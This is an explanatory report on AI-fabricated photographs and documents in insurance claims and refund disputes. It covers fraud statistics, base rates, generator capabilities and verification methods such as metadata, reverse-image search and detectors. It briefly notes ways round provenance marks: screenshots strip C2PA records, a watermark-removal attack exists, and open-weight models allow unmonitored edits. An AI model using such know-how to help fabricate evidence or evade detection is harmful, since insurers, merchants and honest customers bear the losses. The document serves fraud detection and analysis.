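# Synthetic evidence in insurance claims, refunds and consumer disputes

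## How photographs came to settle claims, and what image generators changed

Fabricated evidence is a photograph, video or document made or altered to show something that did not happen. People use it to claim money for damage that the payer cannot see in person, such as a dented car, a spoiled meal or a stained carpet in a holiday flat. People forged receipts and reused other people's photographs long before AI. Image generators, the AI models that make or alter pictures on request, can now produce a believable picture of damage in seconds. Fabricated evidence made with these models is called synthetic evidence.

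The decision-maker on a claim may be a claims handler, a support worker, a merchant, a judge or an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as approving a refund rather than only giving advice. Few of them ever see the object, and decisions based on pictures are common well beyond damage claims. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, mentions banks that accept pictures of cheques and employers that reimburse lunches from pictures of receipts.

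### One claim from start to finish

For example, a driver might back into a bollard in a supermarket car park and dent her rear bumper. That evening she opens her insurer's app and reports the date, the place and what happened. The app asks for photographs, perhaps one of the whole back of the car, one with the number plate in view and one close up. Software then triages the claim, which means deciding how much attention it needs. It checks that her policy was in force, looks for earlier claims on the same car and estimates the repair at £900 (an invented figure, but an ordinary one). Finally, it puts the claim in a fast queue or sends it to a human handler, who can telephone her, ask for more pictures or send an engineer.

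The insurer can now pay, pay in part, refuse or investigate. It pays £650 to her or to the garage, after deducting her £250 excess, the part of any loss she agreed to cover first when she bought the policy. If it had refused, she could have complained to the company and then gone to an ombudsman or a small-claims court, where someone else would have looked at the same three photographs. If she keeps the money and doesn't repair the dent, no mechanic will see the bumper either.

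She pays the £250 herself. The insurer pays the £650 but recovers it over time, because a certain amount of fraud is priced into insurance, as Davison writes in *A new fraud threat for insurers* (2026). Other customers therefore pay for an invented dent through their premiums. Insurers also set money aside for future claims based on past ones, and Debevoise expects that a growing number of undetected, inflated claims would make those reserves harder to estimate. If the insurer wrongly refuses an honest driver's claim, she pays the whole £900 herself.

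In a marketplace dispute, a buyer might photograph a cracked lamp and ask for £40 back. The marketplace may grant a refund without return, which means that it pays on the buyer's word and pictures and the buyer keeps the lamp. It can then take the £40 out of the merchant's balance. The merchant can try to recover the money from the courier, who may answer that the merchant packed the lamp badly, and the buyer's photograph is again the main evidence. The loss falls on whoever cannot pass it on, often the merchant, who then has neither the lamp nor the £40. A marketplace that has charged the refund to the merchant bears none of the loss, so it has little reason of its own to examine the photograph closely.

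### Why firms stopped inspecting the object

An engineer's visit costs about the same for a scratched door as for a wrecked car. If a visit costs £100, the average small claim is worth £650, and one claim in fifty is false, then visiting fifty claimants costs £5,000 and saves £650. Even if the engineer caught every false claim, the visits would pay for themselves only if more than about 15 claims in every 100 were false. Returns have the same problem. A shop that asks for a cracked lamp back pays for postage, unpacking and disposal, and gets nothing it can sell. A takeaway meal can't sensibly be sent back.

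Customers also expect speed, whether they are waiting for an answer about a cold or burnt dinner or for the return of their car. According to Davison, insurers concentrate fraud prevention on the biggest cases and try not to alienate customers they trust, so small claims get the least scrutiny. Apps that let customers make the whole claim on a phone completed the change. The actuarial consultancy Milliman, which studied motor insurers, points out in *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud* that these mobile-first systems also make it easy to submit false photographs and documents.

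All of this rested on the assumption, which few firms had to spell out, that faking the photograph would cost more than the claim was worth. Photographs were never especially hard to falsify. A good retoucher could always have put a dent in a bumper, but hardly anyone would have hired one to win £40 for a lamp.

### The kinds of fabricated evidence, and who makes them

An edited image is a real photograph in which part has been changed. Debevoise prints two before-and-after pairs in which an AI model enlarged minor damage, one showing a car and the other water damage. Such pictures are difficult for a claims handler because nearly everything in them is accurate. The car is the claimant's and really was scratched, the number plate matches, and the light is right for the time of day.

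A fully generated image is made from a typed description, without any photograph of the scene. Milliman describes criminals who use generative AI to make convincing photographs of car crashes that never happened, along with police reports to match.

A claimant can make a false claim without AI by reusing a real photograph, such as a picture of a smashed screen copied from someone's sales listing, or one of a dent that another insurer has already paid for. The image is unaltered, but the claimant lies about when it was taken or whose screen it shows. A detector, which is software trained only to tell whether an image is AI-made, will correctly classify such a picture as not AI-made.

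A forged receipt can support a claimed value for a lost item, and a forged chat screenshot can show a seller promising a refund that the seller never offered. Debevoise's examples include a fabricated employee lunch expense. In April 2026 the Chinese outlets ThePaper and Jiemian News tested faked chat screenshots and used conversational editing to swap portraits, names and dates on images of identity documents, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators and their misuse (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

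Both customers and sellers have been accused of using AI-generated photographs in disputes. In November 2026 a pizzeria owner in Los Angeles caught a customer who had sought a full refund with an AI-generated photograph of a burnt pizza, as Song reported in *AI Refund Scam* (2026). A month earlier, an Airbnb host was accused of using a fabricated photograph of an overflowing toilet to claim A$1,700 from a guest. The guest disputed the picture, and Airbnb rejected the host's request. Walker (2026), in *Airbnb Host Tries To Scam Guest With An AI-Created Image*, presents the fabrication as fact, whereas IBTimes UK's *Airbnb Traveller Hit With A$1,700 Damage Claim* (2026) uses the word "allegedly".

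A merchant can also fake a picture of a carefully padded box, a courier can fake one of a parcel on a doorstep, and a landlord can fake one of a scorched worktop at the end of a tenancy. Fake images can hide damage too. A tenant who wants a deposit back can fake a picture of a spotless kitchen.

### What one sentence now does

An experienced retoucher needs time to paint a dent into a photograph by hand, because the reflections, shadow and grain all have to look right. A current image model needs only the photograph and an instruction. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison gave it an existing line chart and the instruction "add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully". It returned the chart with a raccoon in a lab coat sitting in front of it (Willison, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026). The same method can be used to add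 a dent to a photograph.

Image generators had already become faster by the spring. In PhotoWorkout's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs Gemini Nano Banana 2*, a hands-on test of two models since superseded, Google's model returned pictures in 11 to 24 seconds and OpenAI's took 97 to 149 seconds with its reasoning mode on. The reviewer concluded that AI had not replaced Photoshop but had taken over quick jobs such as adding objects and swapping backgrounds, and adding a crack to a photographed plate is a job of that kind.

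The releases since then have mostly given users more control. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), that model, released to every ChatGPT tier, changes only what the user asks it to and lets users pin a comment to the spot they want altered. Images 2.6 followed on 4 November, and its fastest version can make a picture at low quality in as little as six seconds. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the company's output at 4 billion images a week.

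Google followed on 8 December with Nano Banana 3. *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 2026) calls it the company's most precise image model. The user taps an object, doodles on it or names it, and the model finds its edges and changes only that object. The model can also lift an object out of the picture and fill in what was behind it. *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that all Gemini users aged 18 or over can use the model, within limits that depend on their subscription.

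For claims, this precision probably matters more than extra realism. Older models tended to alter the rest of the picture when they changed one part, so a handler comparing two photographs of the same car had a chance of noticing that the wheel trim had changed as well. That clue is disappearing, and a second or third photograph also helps less than it used to. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps people and objects consistent between pictures, and Wu and colleagues conclude that agreement among images made from the same reference images is weak corroboration.

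### What the makers do about it

The large companies check requests and mark results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the checks. A language model reads the request and refuses it if it breaks the rules, and a second model examines any picture the user uploads, then the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested this system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. A forbidden image got past every check in 1.09% of cases with the more precise version of the model and 1.41% with the faster one, compared with 1.64% for the previous generation.

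Those figures are low, but they have little to do with insurance. The results cover sexual content, hate, violence, extremism and several other categories, but fraud is not reported separately. The closest category, violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, has the highest failure rates in the set, 2.86% and 3.27%. A filter would struggle to stop fraudulent claims anyway, because a picture of a dented bumper is harmless in itself. A body shop might want one for training, or a film crew for a storyboard. The deception happens later, on the claim form, which the image company cannot see. Wu and colleagues urge providers to scrutinise requests for identity cards, corporate notices, clinical scans, crisis scenes and likenesses of real people. Their list does not include everyday subjects such as burnt pizza, and it is hard to see how it could.

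Companies can mark generated images without guessing what the user intends. OpenAI and Google attach a provenance record (signed data on which device or program made the file and what was changed) in a common format called C2PA, and add SynthID, an invisible watermark in the pixels. Keverenge reports that every Nano Banana 3 image carries both. But a screenshot can strip the record, and Wu and colleagues cite MarkNull, an attack from August 2026 that removes watermarks. Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 is also open-weight, so anyone can download it and edit a chosen region of a photograph on their own machine, without going through a hosted service that could monitor the edit. A mark on a claimant's picture is therefore strong evidence that a model made or altered it, but the absence of a mark proves little.

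### Errors, base rates and the burden of proof

Anyone who checks photographs, by eye or with software, will make two kinds of mistake. The miss rate is the share of fabricated images accepted as real, and the false alarm rate is the share of real images rejected as fabricated. False alarms are a practical concern. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, reports that Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at that British claims firm, is concerned that people are dismissing real footage.

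How far a warning from a check can be trusted depends on the check's miss rate, its false alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of all submitted claims that rest on fabricated evidence. Suppose a check misses 10% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 1,000 claims come in and the base rate is 2%, the check catches 18 of the 20 false claims but also flags 49 of the 980 honest ones, so nearly three in four flagged claims are honest. If the base rate is 20%, the same check flags 180 false claims and 40 honest ones, so about four in five warnings are right.

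Experienced professionals in Milliman's research did no better than chance at spotting AI-manipulated photographs of damage. This suggests that the unaided eye is roughly as reliable as a coin toss, which would miss half of the fabricated claims and wrongly flag half of the genuine ones. The flagged claims would then contain the same proportion of fabrications as the claims that passed.

When neither the picture nor anything else settles the facts, the burden of proof determines which side loses. In a civil court, the person asking for money normally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, so the driver must first show that her car has a dent. An insurer that accuses her of fraud normally has to prove it. Debevoise notes that this means showing intentional and material deception rather than a mistake or an optimistic estimate, and that insurers without firm proof often pay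 the undisputed part of a claim and deny the rest.

Judges don't ordinarily oversee refund desks, so a desk can choose its own rule about who must prove what, often without describing it as a rule. If an app pays whenever the buyer sends a picture, the burden of proof falls on the merchant, who has to find a way to show that a lamp in the buyer's kitchen is intact. Refusing whenever a detector flags the picture shifts the burden to the buyer, who may have no other evidence except another photograph.

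## How common fabricated evidence is

How far a handler can trust a warning that evidence is fabricated depends on how common fabricated evidence is. British insurers publish a lot about fraud, but not this base rate. Their figures cover detected fraud of every kind, usually in pounds.

### What the British totals count

The broadest total comes from the Association of British Insurers, the industry's trade body, which reported that insurers detected £1.16bn of fraudulent general insurance claims in 2024, in 98,400 cases. Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims* reports that the value rose to £1.34bn in 2025, although the number of cases fell by 2.7% to 93,900. The average detected claim was £14,300, the second-highest on record.

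The ABI breaks these cases down by type of policy and type of dishonesty. Motor insurance accounts for 51,900 cases and £625m, property for 17,700 and £201m, and travel for 4,500 and £8.6m. The most common type of dishonesty is exaggerated loss, where someone inflates the cost of a claim, with 26,900 cases. Contrived incidents, which people stage or invent to make a claim, rose by 30% to about 5,600. Neither breakdown is based on the evidence submitted. A driver who uses an image model to make a real dent look deeper and a driver who pads the repair bill would both count as exaggerated loss, and a staged crash can come with genuine photographs.

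If many small claims had used easily made fakes in 2025 and insurers had caught them, the number of detected cases would have risen and their average value would have fallen. Instead, the number fell and the average rose, which suggests that either there was no such surge or insurers missed it. Travel insurance was the exception, with detected cases rising by 85% and their total value by only 16%, so the average fell from roughly £3,000 to £1,900. A surge in small faked claims could explain this, but so could a new screening tool that insurers began using that year.

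The ABI attributes the higher total to fraudsters going after bigger payouts, and Hughes (2026) repeats that explanation in the headline *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*. But as Davison pointed out, insurers concentrate their fraud checks on the biggest cases, so they are more likely to find large frauds.

Individual insurers' totals have the same limits. Aviva found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233m in 2025. It says a growing number of claimants, especially drivers, are sending in AI-made pictures and doctored documents, but doesn't give the number. Most of its account of the year concerns a shift from staged collisions to inflated bills for repairs, hire cars and injuries. The value of detected liability fraud rose by 32% because of exaggerated lost earnings, rehabilitation costs and injuries, which photos of vehicle damage can't settle.

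The OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), an AI-written summary on the organisation's incident monitor, attributes more than £230m of fraudulent claims to the use of AI tools. But that figure is the total for all the fraud Aviva detected, including invented whiplash injuries, not just fraud involving AI.

*Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) reports 4,359 bogus casualty, motor and property claims over twelve months. They average about £25,000 each, far more than the claims for the cracked lamp and the burnt pizza. Claims of around £25,000 usually get a human investigator. Small claims, such as the one for the £650 bumper, usually don't, and they add very little to a total in pounds even when someone catches them.

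### The doctored images that insurers caught

Admiral detected £86.8m of fraudulent motor, home and travel claims in 2025, up 71% from £50.9m in 2024, according to its report *The White Lie Effect*. The company attributes the rise partly to customers exaggerating their claims and partly to its own improved detection, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

The images it rejected included one of a designer watch that someone had made to look damaged with an AI filter. Another claimant tried to claim twice for the same damaged car by showing it with a different number plate. Others used Photoshop to add damage to the back of a vehicle and to a pair of designer shoes, and one submitted photographs of damaged luggage found on the internet. Only the watch image was definitely made with AI. The Photoshop edits could have been made twenty years ago, and the luggage photographs needed no editing.

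Admiral's staff describe many of the manipulated images as amateurish, which is to be expected because these are only the fakes that were caught. The Dutch insurers' association gives a similar example in its annual factsheet, Verbond van Verzekeraars (2025). A man claimed €500 for a broken television soon after buying his policy, but his photographs also showed a clock displaying a date before the policy began. The insurer refused the claim and cancelled the cover. If he had cropped out the clock, he might well have been paid, and the fraud would not appear in any statistics.

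### Why detected fraud is not actual fraud

The number of frauds detected is the number committed multiplied by the share that insurers find. Suppose claimants make 1,000 false claims one year and an insurer catches 30% of them. The next year they make only 900, but the insurer has bought better software and catches half. The insurer will report a 50% rise in fraud, from 300 cases to 450, although fraud actually fell by 10%. Better detection could account for much of Admiral's 71% rise, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

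Fabricated photographs are especially likely to go uncounted. Milliman's study *Accidents that never happened* (Gaweda, van Es and colleagues, 2025) found that people could only guess which photographs were fake, and that off-the-shelf detection tools gave mixed results. Once a handler accepts a faked dent, the paid claim looks identical in the records to an honest one, without the witnesses, phone records or family ties between drivers that can expose a staged crash. Simon Klust, who heads the City of London Police's insurance fraud unit, said the ABI's total was probably "just the tip of the iceberg". He is likely to be right, although no one has measured how much fraud goes undetected.

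Totals can also be too high. Aviva's 18,400 are suspect claims, and some wrongly suspected people will give up rather than argue, so their claims can stay in the count as fraud. The value of the claims is uncertain too. Aviva rejects an entire home claim if it finds part of it dishonest, so a customer with £5,000 of real water damage who adds an invented £500 rug would be paid nothing. Aviva does not explain whether such a case adds £500 or £5,500 to its total.

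Mergers raise insurers' fraud totals without any change in behaviour. Aviva bought Direct Line in July 2025, and its 2025 total is the first to include the Direct Line brands. Insurance Business' *Insurance fraud in UK climbs to record £1.16 billion* reports that Aviva blocked over 6,000 fraudulent claims worth more than £60m in the first half of that year, before the purchase. Doubling those figures gives roughly 12,000 claims and £120m for a full year, well short of the 2025 total of 18,400 claims and £233m. Much of the gap is probably due to Direct Line, which was presumably already catching fraud before the purchase, though a busy second half would have the same effect. Headlines tend to use the larger total, but Aviva's year-on-year comparisons exclude Direct Line and show a 39% rise in the value of detected motor fraud and a 15% rise in home fraud.

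The ABI revises its fraud figures. It first counted 84,400 fraudulent claims for 2023, the figure given in *Allianz turns to AI to tackle huge spike in insurance fraud* (Garlick, 2025), and later raised the count to 88,100. The 98,400 cases in 2024 were a 12% rise on the revised count, but would have been a 17% rise on the original. The value of the 2024 cases has since moved from £1.16bn to £1.18bn, and a subsequent 2.7% fall to 93,900 cases implies that the 2024 count has dropped to about 96,500. These are ordinary corrections, but some are as large as the annual changes that articles report.

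### The one well-known count of altered images

Allianz UK came closest to counting manipulated evidence directly. In its results for 2023, it reported a 300% rise in cases in which people used apps to distort real images, videos and documents. It called these "shallowfakes" rather than deepfakes because they could be made with ordinary editing software. The rise was between 2021–22 and 2022–23, according to PetaPixel's *Fraudsters Are Editing Photos of Damaged Vehicles to Claim Insurance* (2024). The article includes one of the pictures, a photograph from a tradesman's social media page to which fraudsters had added a dent in the bumper.

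The figure is a percentage, and the underlying counts are not public. A rise of 300% could mean that cases went from 10 to 40 or from 1,000 to 4,000, which would call for quite different responses. The figure also covers a period when few people had used an AI image generator, so it is useful as history but is weak evidence about 2026.

Auto Express nonetheless attributed the 300% rise to scammers using AI and applied it to the entire insurance industry. It also said the cases had trebled, but a 300% rise means they quadrupled.

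Matt Gilham, a fraud consultant, told Insurance Times that the true frequency of fraudulent evidence, particularly documents, is "still not consistently quantified". He added that insurers' own processes can undermine the tools that check images, for example by stripping out a photograph's metadata (the record of when, where and on what device it was taken) when the customer submits it. Without that metadata, an insurer cannot easily go back and count how many of last year's pictures were false.

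### What claims managers and customers tell surveys

Without counts, people rely on surveys. The most quoted is Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026). Verisk, an American data company that sells fraud detection to insurers, commissioned two surveys between December 2025 and January 2026. One polled 1,000 American adults who own a smartphone, computer or tablet, and the other polled 300 claims professionals at manager level or above.

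Nearly all (99%) of the claims professionals had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation. This figure doesn't measure how common fabrication is, because a manager whose department handles 50,000 claims a year could answer yes after seeing one doctored receipt. The answer would be the same whether one claim in ten or one in ten thousand were false. The wording also covers manipulation done without AI.

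Among consumers, 36% thought it at least somewhat likely that they would slightly edit a picture or document to support a claim, even against the insurer's rules. The share was 55% among Generation Z and 12% among baby boomers. Some may have had harmless edits in mind, since 52% of consumers think it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast so that damage is easier to see. Far fewer accept editing a photograph to exaggerate damage (15%) or creating a photograph of damage that never happened (13%). Even 13% is surprisingly high, but it measures what people find acceptable in a survey, and most of that 13% may never file a claim with a false picture.

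Among the managers, 58% were very confident that they could detect edits to real photographs or videos, but only 32% were very confident that they could detect deepfakes. Both figures look high given Milliman's comparison of detection to a coin toss. The managers seem partly aware of this, since 66% also believed that digital media fraud goes undetected often or very often.

Many of the insurers Verisk surveyed used several detection methods. Automated detection from an outside vendor was the most common, at 65%, followed by general consumer AI image detectors at 58%, detectors built in-house at 50%, manual review at 44% and other automated tools without AI at 20%. Of the insurers that rely on manual review, half require it for every submission and 42% only for suspicious or high-risk ones, so perhaps one insurer in five has a person check every submission. The main difficulties insurers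 reported included detection tools missing too many fraudulent submissions (38%) and producing too many false positives (35%).

In an older British survey, 200 claims handlers estimated how many claims involved documents created or altered with AI. Sprout.ai, a company that sells AI to insurers, commissioned the survey from the polling firm Censuswide. Carrier Management (2024) reports that 64% suspected this in 5–10% of all claims. According to InsurTech Insights' *UK Insurance Fraud Surges as AI Tools Aid in Falsifying Claims*, 19% put the share as high as one in four, and 93% thought claims under about £2,000 were more likely to be affected.

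The handlers were reporting suspicions they had no means of checking. Press accounts of what they said also conflict. InsurTech Insights reports that 65% of handlers had noticed a rise in fraud since 2021, while Carrier Management reports that most of them estimated a 65% rise. What they said about small claims is more believable, because insurers check those least.

Other surveys ask people whether they have ever cheated. In Admiral's survey, 13% of respondents admitted inflating an insurance claim. In France, Tessi (2025), a company that sells document checks, cites a study in which 20% of policyholders had falsified at least one document that insurers commonly ask for. Both figures cover a person's whole life. If respondents have made five claims each on average, and those who cheated did so once, then 13% of people corresponds to 2.6% of claims, and 20% to 4%. Five is a guess, and some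 respondents will have lied to the pollster.

### Figures from other countries

Dutch insurers confirmed 7,976 cases of fraud in claims and applications for cover in 2023, according to Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Aanpak verzekeringsfraude leidt tot 86 miljoen besparing* (2024). This was well below the 2022 figure, partly because insurers had changed how they recorded cases. In 2024 the number rose to more than 9,000, worth €96m, according to NL Times' *Dutch insurers detect record 9,000 fraud cases, prevent €96 million in losses* (2025).

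In the same year, British insurers counted 98,400 fraudulent claims and an estimated 684,800 fraudulent applications. Britain has about four times as many people as the Netherlands, so these figures imply a fraud rate per person more than twenty times the Dutch rate. The gap probably exists because Dutch insurers count only cases they have proved, while British insurers include every application their software rejected.

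Polish insurers reported nearly PLN 800m of claims fraud in 2025, up 18% from PLN 675m. The Polish Chamber of Insurance includes both successful and attempted fraud in this figure. These totals all cover insurance fraud in general, so they don't show how common fabricated photographs are. A country's total also depends heavily on what its insurers count as fraud.

### Numbers to leave alone

The figure that appears most often in articles about AI and insurance is $308.6bn a year. It is an estimate of what all insurance fraud costs the United States, from a 2022 study by the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud (Araullo, 2026, *Generative AI rewrites the playbook on insurance fraud*). Image generators were only just reaching the public that year. Even so, SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* puts the figure directly under a heading about the fast growth of AI-made images, and *How Insurers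 Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud* (Hever, 2026) opens with a rounded version.

Car and home claims make up only a small part of it. The Coalition estimates roughly $45bn for property and casualty insurance, the American category that includes both. ProgramBusiness' *Winning the Fight Against P&C Insurance Fraud with AI-Powered Multimodal Technologies* gives $122bn for the same category and estimates that 10% of such claims are fraudulent. The two totals can't both be right, and neither is specific to fabricated evidence.

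Insurance Thought Leadership's *Gen AI Fuels Insurance Fraud Arms Race* reports that AI-enhanced insurance fraud cases in the United States rose from fewer than 20,000 in 2022 to more than 80,000 in 2025. It credits the reinsurer Gen Re but gives no method and doesn't define an AI-enhanced case. The estimate isn't in Araullo's account of Gen Re's analysis from April 2026, where the only 20,000 is the number of fake identity documents that criminals can produce at one time. Gen Re may have published the estimate elsewhere. Insurers themselves do not count these cases, so the figure is of no use to a decision-maker until someone can show how the cases were counted.

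The Association of British Insurers puts the average fake claim at £14,300 and counts 93,900 detected cases a year. SAS's *Can you spot the fake claim?* says the average in Britain is £84,000 and that one claim in seven is proven fraudulent, crediting the payments company Adyen. If the 93,900 cases were one claim in seven, British insurers would receive only about 657,000 claims a year for all the cars, homes, holidays and businesses they cover, which is far too few.

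Another error began with the ABI, which mistakenly described the 51,700 motor frauds of 2024 as 53% of the claims made that year, when they were 53% of the *fraudulent* claims detected. The headline of Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025) repeats the mistake, attributing 53% of claims to motor scams.

### What base rate the evidence allows

Detected fraud gives a rough minimum for how common fabricated evidence is. The ABI's figures don't include the total number of claims, but if British insurers receive about five million a year (an assumed round number), the 93,900 cases of detected fraud are just under 2% of them. Only some of those cases involved a fabricated photograph or document. If a quarter did, insurers catch fabricated evidence in about 0.5% of claims, and the true rate must be higher by however much they miss.

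The upper bound is less certain than the lower one. The Sprout.ai handlers mostly suspected 5–10% of claims. The American estimate that 10% of property and casualty claims are fraudulent covers all fraud, including many kinds that need no false picture. A fabrication rate above 10% across ordinary insurance claims would therefore exceed even the higher estimates for all fraud combined. Converting the lifetime survey results into a comparable rate requires a guess, and gives 2–4%.

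Fabricated evidence probably appears in 0.5% to 10% of insurance claims, and a figure in the low single digits fits most of the available data. The rate could be higher among small claims that insurers settle on photographs alone, where handlers are more suspicious but inspect less. AI accounts for only some of this fabrication, and nobody has published a sound way to separate it from the rest. Merchants should not apply this range to refund requests, which come from different people with different incentives.

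Where the true rate falls in this twentyfold range matters a good deal for how a handler treats a warning. The check described earlier misses 10% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 0.5% of claims were false, about eleven in twelve flagged claims would be honest. If 10% were false, about one in three flagged claims would be honest.

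## Checking a photograph that has been submitted

Fabricated evidence probably appears in a few claims out of every hundred, so a submitted photograph is more likely genuine than not, and each check raises or lowers the handler's small initial suspicion. The easiest check is to compare the photograph with the object and the claimant's account. The handler can then search for earlier copies of the image, open the file's metadata and run a detector.

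### Damage that doesn't fit the object or the story

Damage depends on the material and on what hit it. A plastic bumper flexes, scuffs and splits, whereas a steel door creases, and a bollard leaves a narrow upright mark no higher than itself. A handler who has looked at hundreds of bumpers can judge whether a bollard could have caused the dent in a photograph. The surroundings should also fit the claimant's account. If a driver reported an accident on a wet night and the photograph shows dry, sunlit tarmac, the difference needs explaining, although she may have taken the picture the next morning.

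*Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) reports interviews with 29 merchants and platform workers, many of whom described checks of this kind. One merchant grew suspicious of a plastic phone case that had snapped neatly across the middle. Another rejected a complaint about a detached zip because the manufacturer embeds the zip in the garment, so it couldn't have fallen off a new one. A platform worker noticed that the cracks in an eggshell had oddly regular edges. Staff also compare the picture with the customer's description, the chat log and the delivery record. For expensive goods, one worker and two colleagues discuss the case before deciding.

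Generated images can pass this check because image models are trained on photographs of real damage. A buyer who has never seen a rotten durian can still generate a picture of one, and the interviewees had seen AI-generated mould on durians and cracks along the edges of shoes. Edited images of real damage are even harder to catch this way, because if the driver did hit the bollard and then used a model to deepen the dent, the mark is in the right place and has the right shape.

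Examining a photograph will not expose people who stage an event and then take a real picture of it. The interviewees described buyers who ripped holes in clothes or broke mirrors on purpose, and one who damaged a single part of a necklace so that the rest stayed usable.

Genuine damage can look strange, so an oddity in a photograph is a reason to ask the claimant about it. A photograph that passes the check shows only that the event could have happened. Staff don't always get much help in telling genuine photographs from fake ones. One platform worker said they were told in training to be vigilant, but "there is no practical guidance on how to be vigilant".

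### Documents whose numbers disagree

Receipts and invoices can be checked for consistency, unlike a photograph of a dent, because they contain numbers that should agree. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether experienced reviewers notice when such numbers don't agree. They started with 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms belonging to one team member. AI coding agents replaced the name, address and identity numbers but kept the layout and every amount, producing 134 forged files for three invented loan applicants. Three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors then reviewed one applicant each, without knowing that the files had been altered.

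Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements (10.6%) pointed to a real sign of the forgery. All 14 concerned mismatched numbers, such as an account number that differed between the summary and detail pages of one statement. The reviewers also complained about visual features, such as transactions that seemed cropped or backgrounds that seemed inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same features.

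The reviewers caught 9 of 23 when the mismatch was inside a single file, but 5 of 78 when they had to compare files. They caught nothing in the 31 files with no mismatch. A simple program that listed every account and tax number in the folder would probably have found most of the 78.

Three reviewers are too few to give a rate for the profession. The study also included no genuine files, and it comes from Scam.ai, an anti-fraud company with an interest in the result. It does suggest where to focus when checking a receipt. A handler can add up the lines, recalculate the tax, and compare the date and total with a card statement. A receipt that adds up may still be false, because the forger may have done the same sums.

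### Earlier copies of the image

Reverse-image search reduces a picture to a short numerical fingerprint of its shapes and its pattern of light and dark, then looks for close matches in an index. The fingerprint describes the overall look of the picture rather than the exact contents of the file, so it usually still matches after resizing or moderate compression. Heavy cropping can hide a match.

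An insurer can search the open web for copied pictures, like the luggage photographs Admiral's claimant took from the internet, and search its own past claims for a dent it paid for last year. Neither search will show that the same picture has gone to a competitor. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* describes a merchant who found that one manipulated photograph had supported claims against four shops at once. Merchants therefore post suspicious pictures in chat groups, where someone may recognise the background or the defect.

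A copy that appeared online before the claimed accident is about the best evidence a handler can get from a photograph alone, because it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at spotting flaws in the image. The handler still has to find out who posted the copy and when, since there can be an innocent reason for it. The driver may have posted a picture of her dent on an owners' forum on the night of the accident, and a buyer may have properly sent the same picture to both the shop and the courier.

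Finding no match proves much less than finding one. Reverse-image search still catches people who reuse a picture, but a claimant can now generate a new one for every claim, and a fully generated image has no earlier copy. The original behind an edited image may exist only on the claimant's phone. Coverage is also patchy. Interviewees said that a dedicated search database was still under construction, and 10 of the 29 thought that privacy rules hindered the sharing of fraud data between platforms.

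### Metadata

The Exif metadata that a phone writes into each photograph normally records the device and the time, and sometimes the place. Editing software may add its own name. One platform worker in the Chinese study described checking this data to see whether a phone or an AI model had produced the picture.

For the driver in the car park, a handler would hope to find three photographs from the same phone, taken on the evening she reported. A photograph dated before the policy began would be a serious problem for her. If the photographs came from two different phones, or the files contained the name of an editing program, the handler would have reason to ask her about it.

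Submitted photographs often have no camera metadata. A screenshot is a new file that records the time of the screenshot and none of the camera's data. Many messaging apps remove metadata when they compress a picture for sending, and some insurers' own upload systems do the same, as the fraud consultant Matt Gilham complained. Missing metadata is therefore normal for both honest and dishonest claimants.

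Complete Exif data doesn't prove that a photograph is genuine, because the data is unsigned and free software can rewrite it. A phone also records genuine Exif data when someone uses it to photograph a screen or a print. Provenance records are signed, which makes them harder to alter, but few photographs submitted with claims arrive with one intact.

A photograph's metadata can contradict a claim for innocent reasons. The phone's clock may be wrong, or the claimant may have opened the picture in an editing app to crop out a child or brighten a dark garage. Metadata that fits the claim makes it slightly more believable, and the handler can ask the claimant about any specific contradiction.

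### How well people and AI models judge by eye

If the story is consistent, the search finds nothing and the metadata is blank, the handler has only the picture to judge. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested how well people and AI models do this, using the kind of photograph that people submit in everyday disputes. They collected 200 real photographs, 20 in each of ten categories, including car damage, spoiled food, broken electronics, parcels on doorsteps and receipts. They excluded polished studio shots and kept pictures with poor light, blur and clumsy framing.

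The AI model GPT-4o then wrote a detailed description of each photograph. Six image generators each made one picture from every description, for a total of 1,200 fully generated images. The researchers called the whole set SLED-1400.

The participants were 136 adults recruited online, with no forensic training required. Each judged 20 images, half of them real, and could answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure". They knew that some images might be AI-made, and they couldn't zoom in. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL, four models that take images as well as text, judged all 1,400 images.

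Excluding the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure", people were right 64.8% of the time, with a miss rate of 34.6% and a false alarm rate of 35.8%. Results varied widely between generators. This table shows the share of each generator's images that people, the four models on average, and the best of three dedicated detectors identified as AI-made.

| Generator | People | Four multimodal models | Best dedicated detector |
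|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 14.5% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
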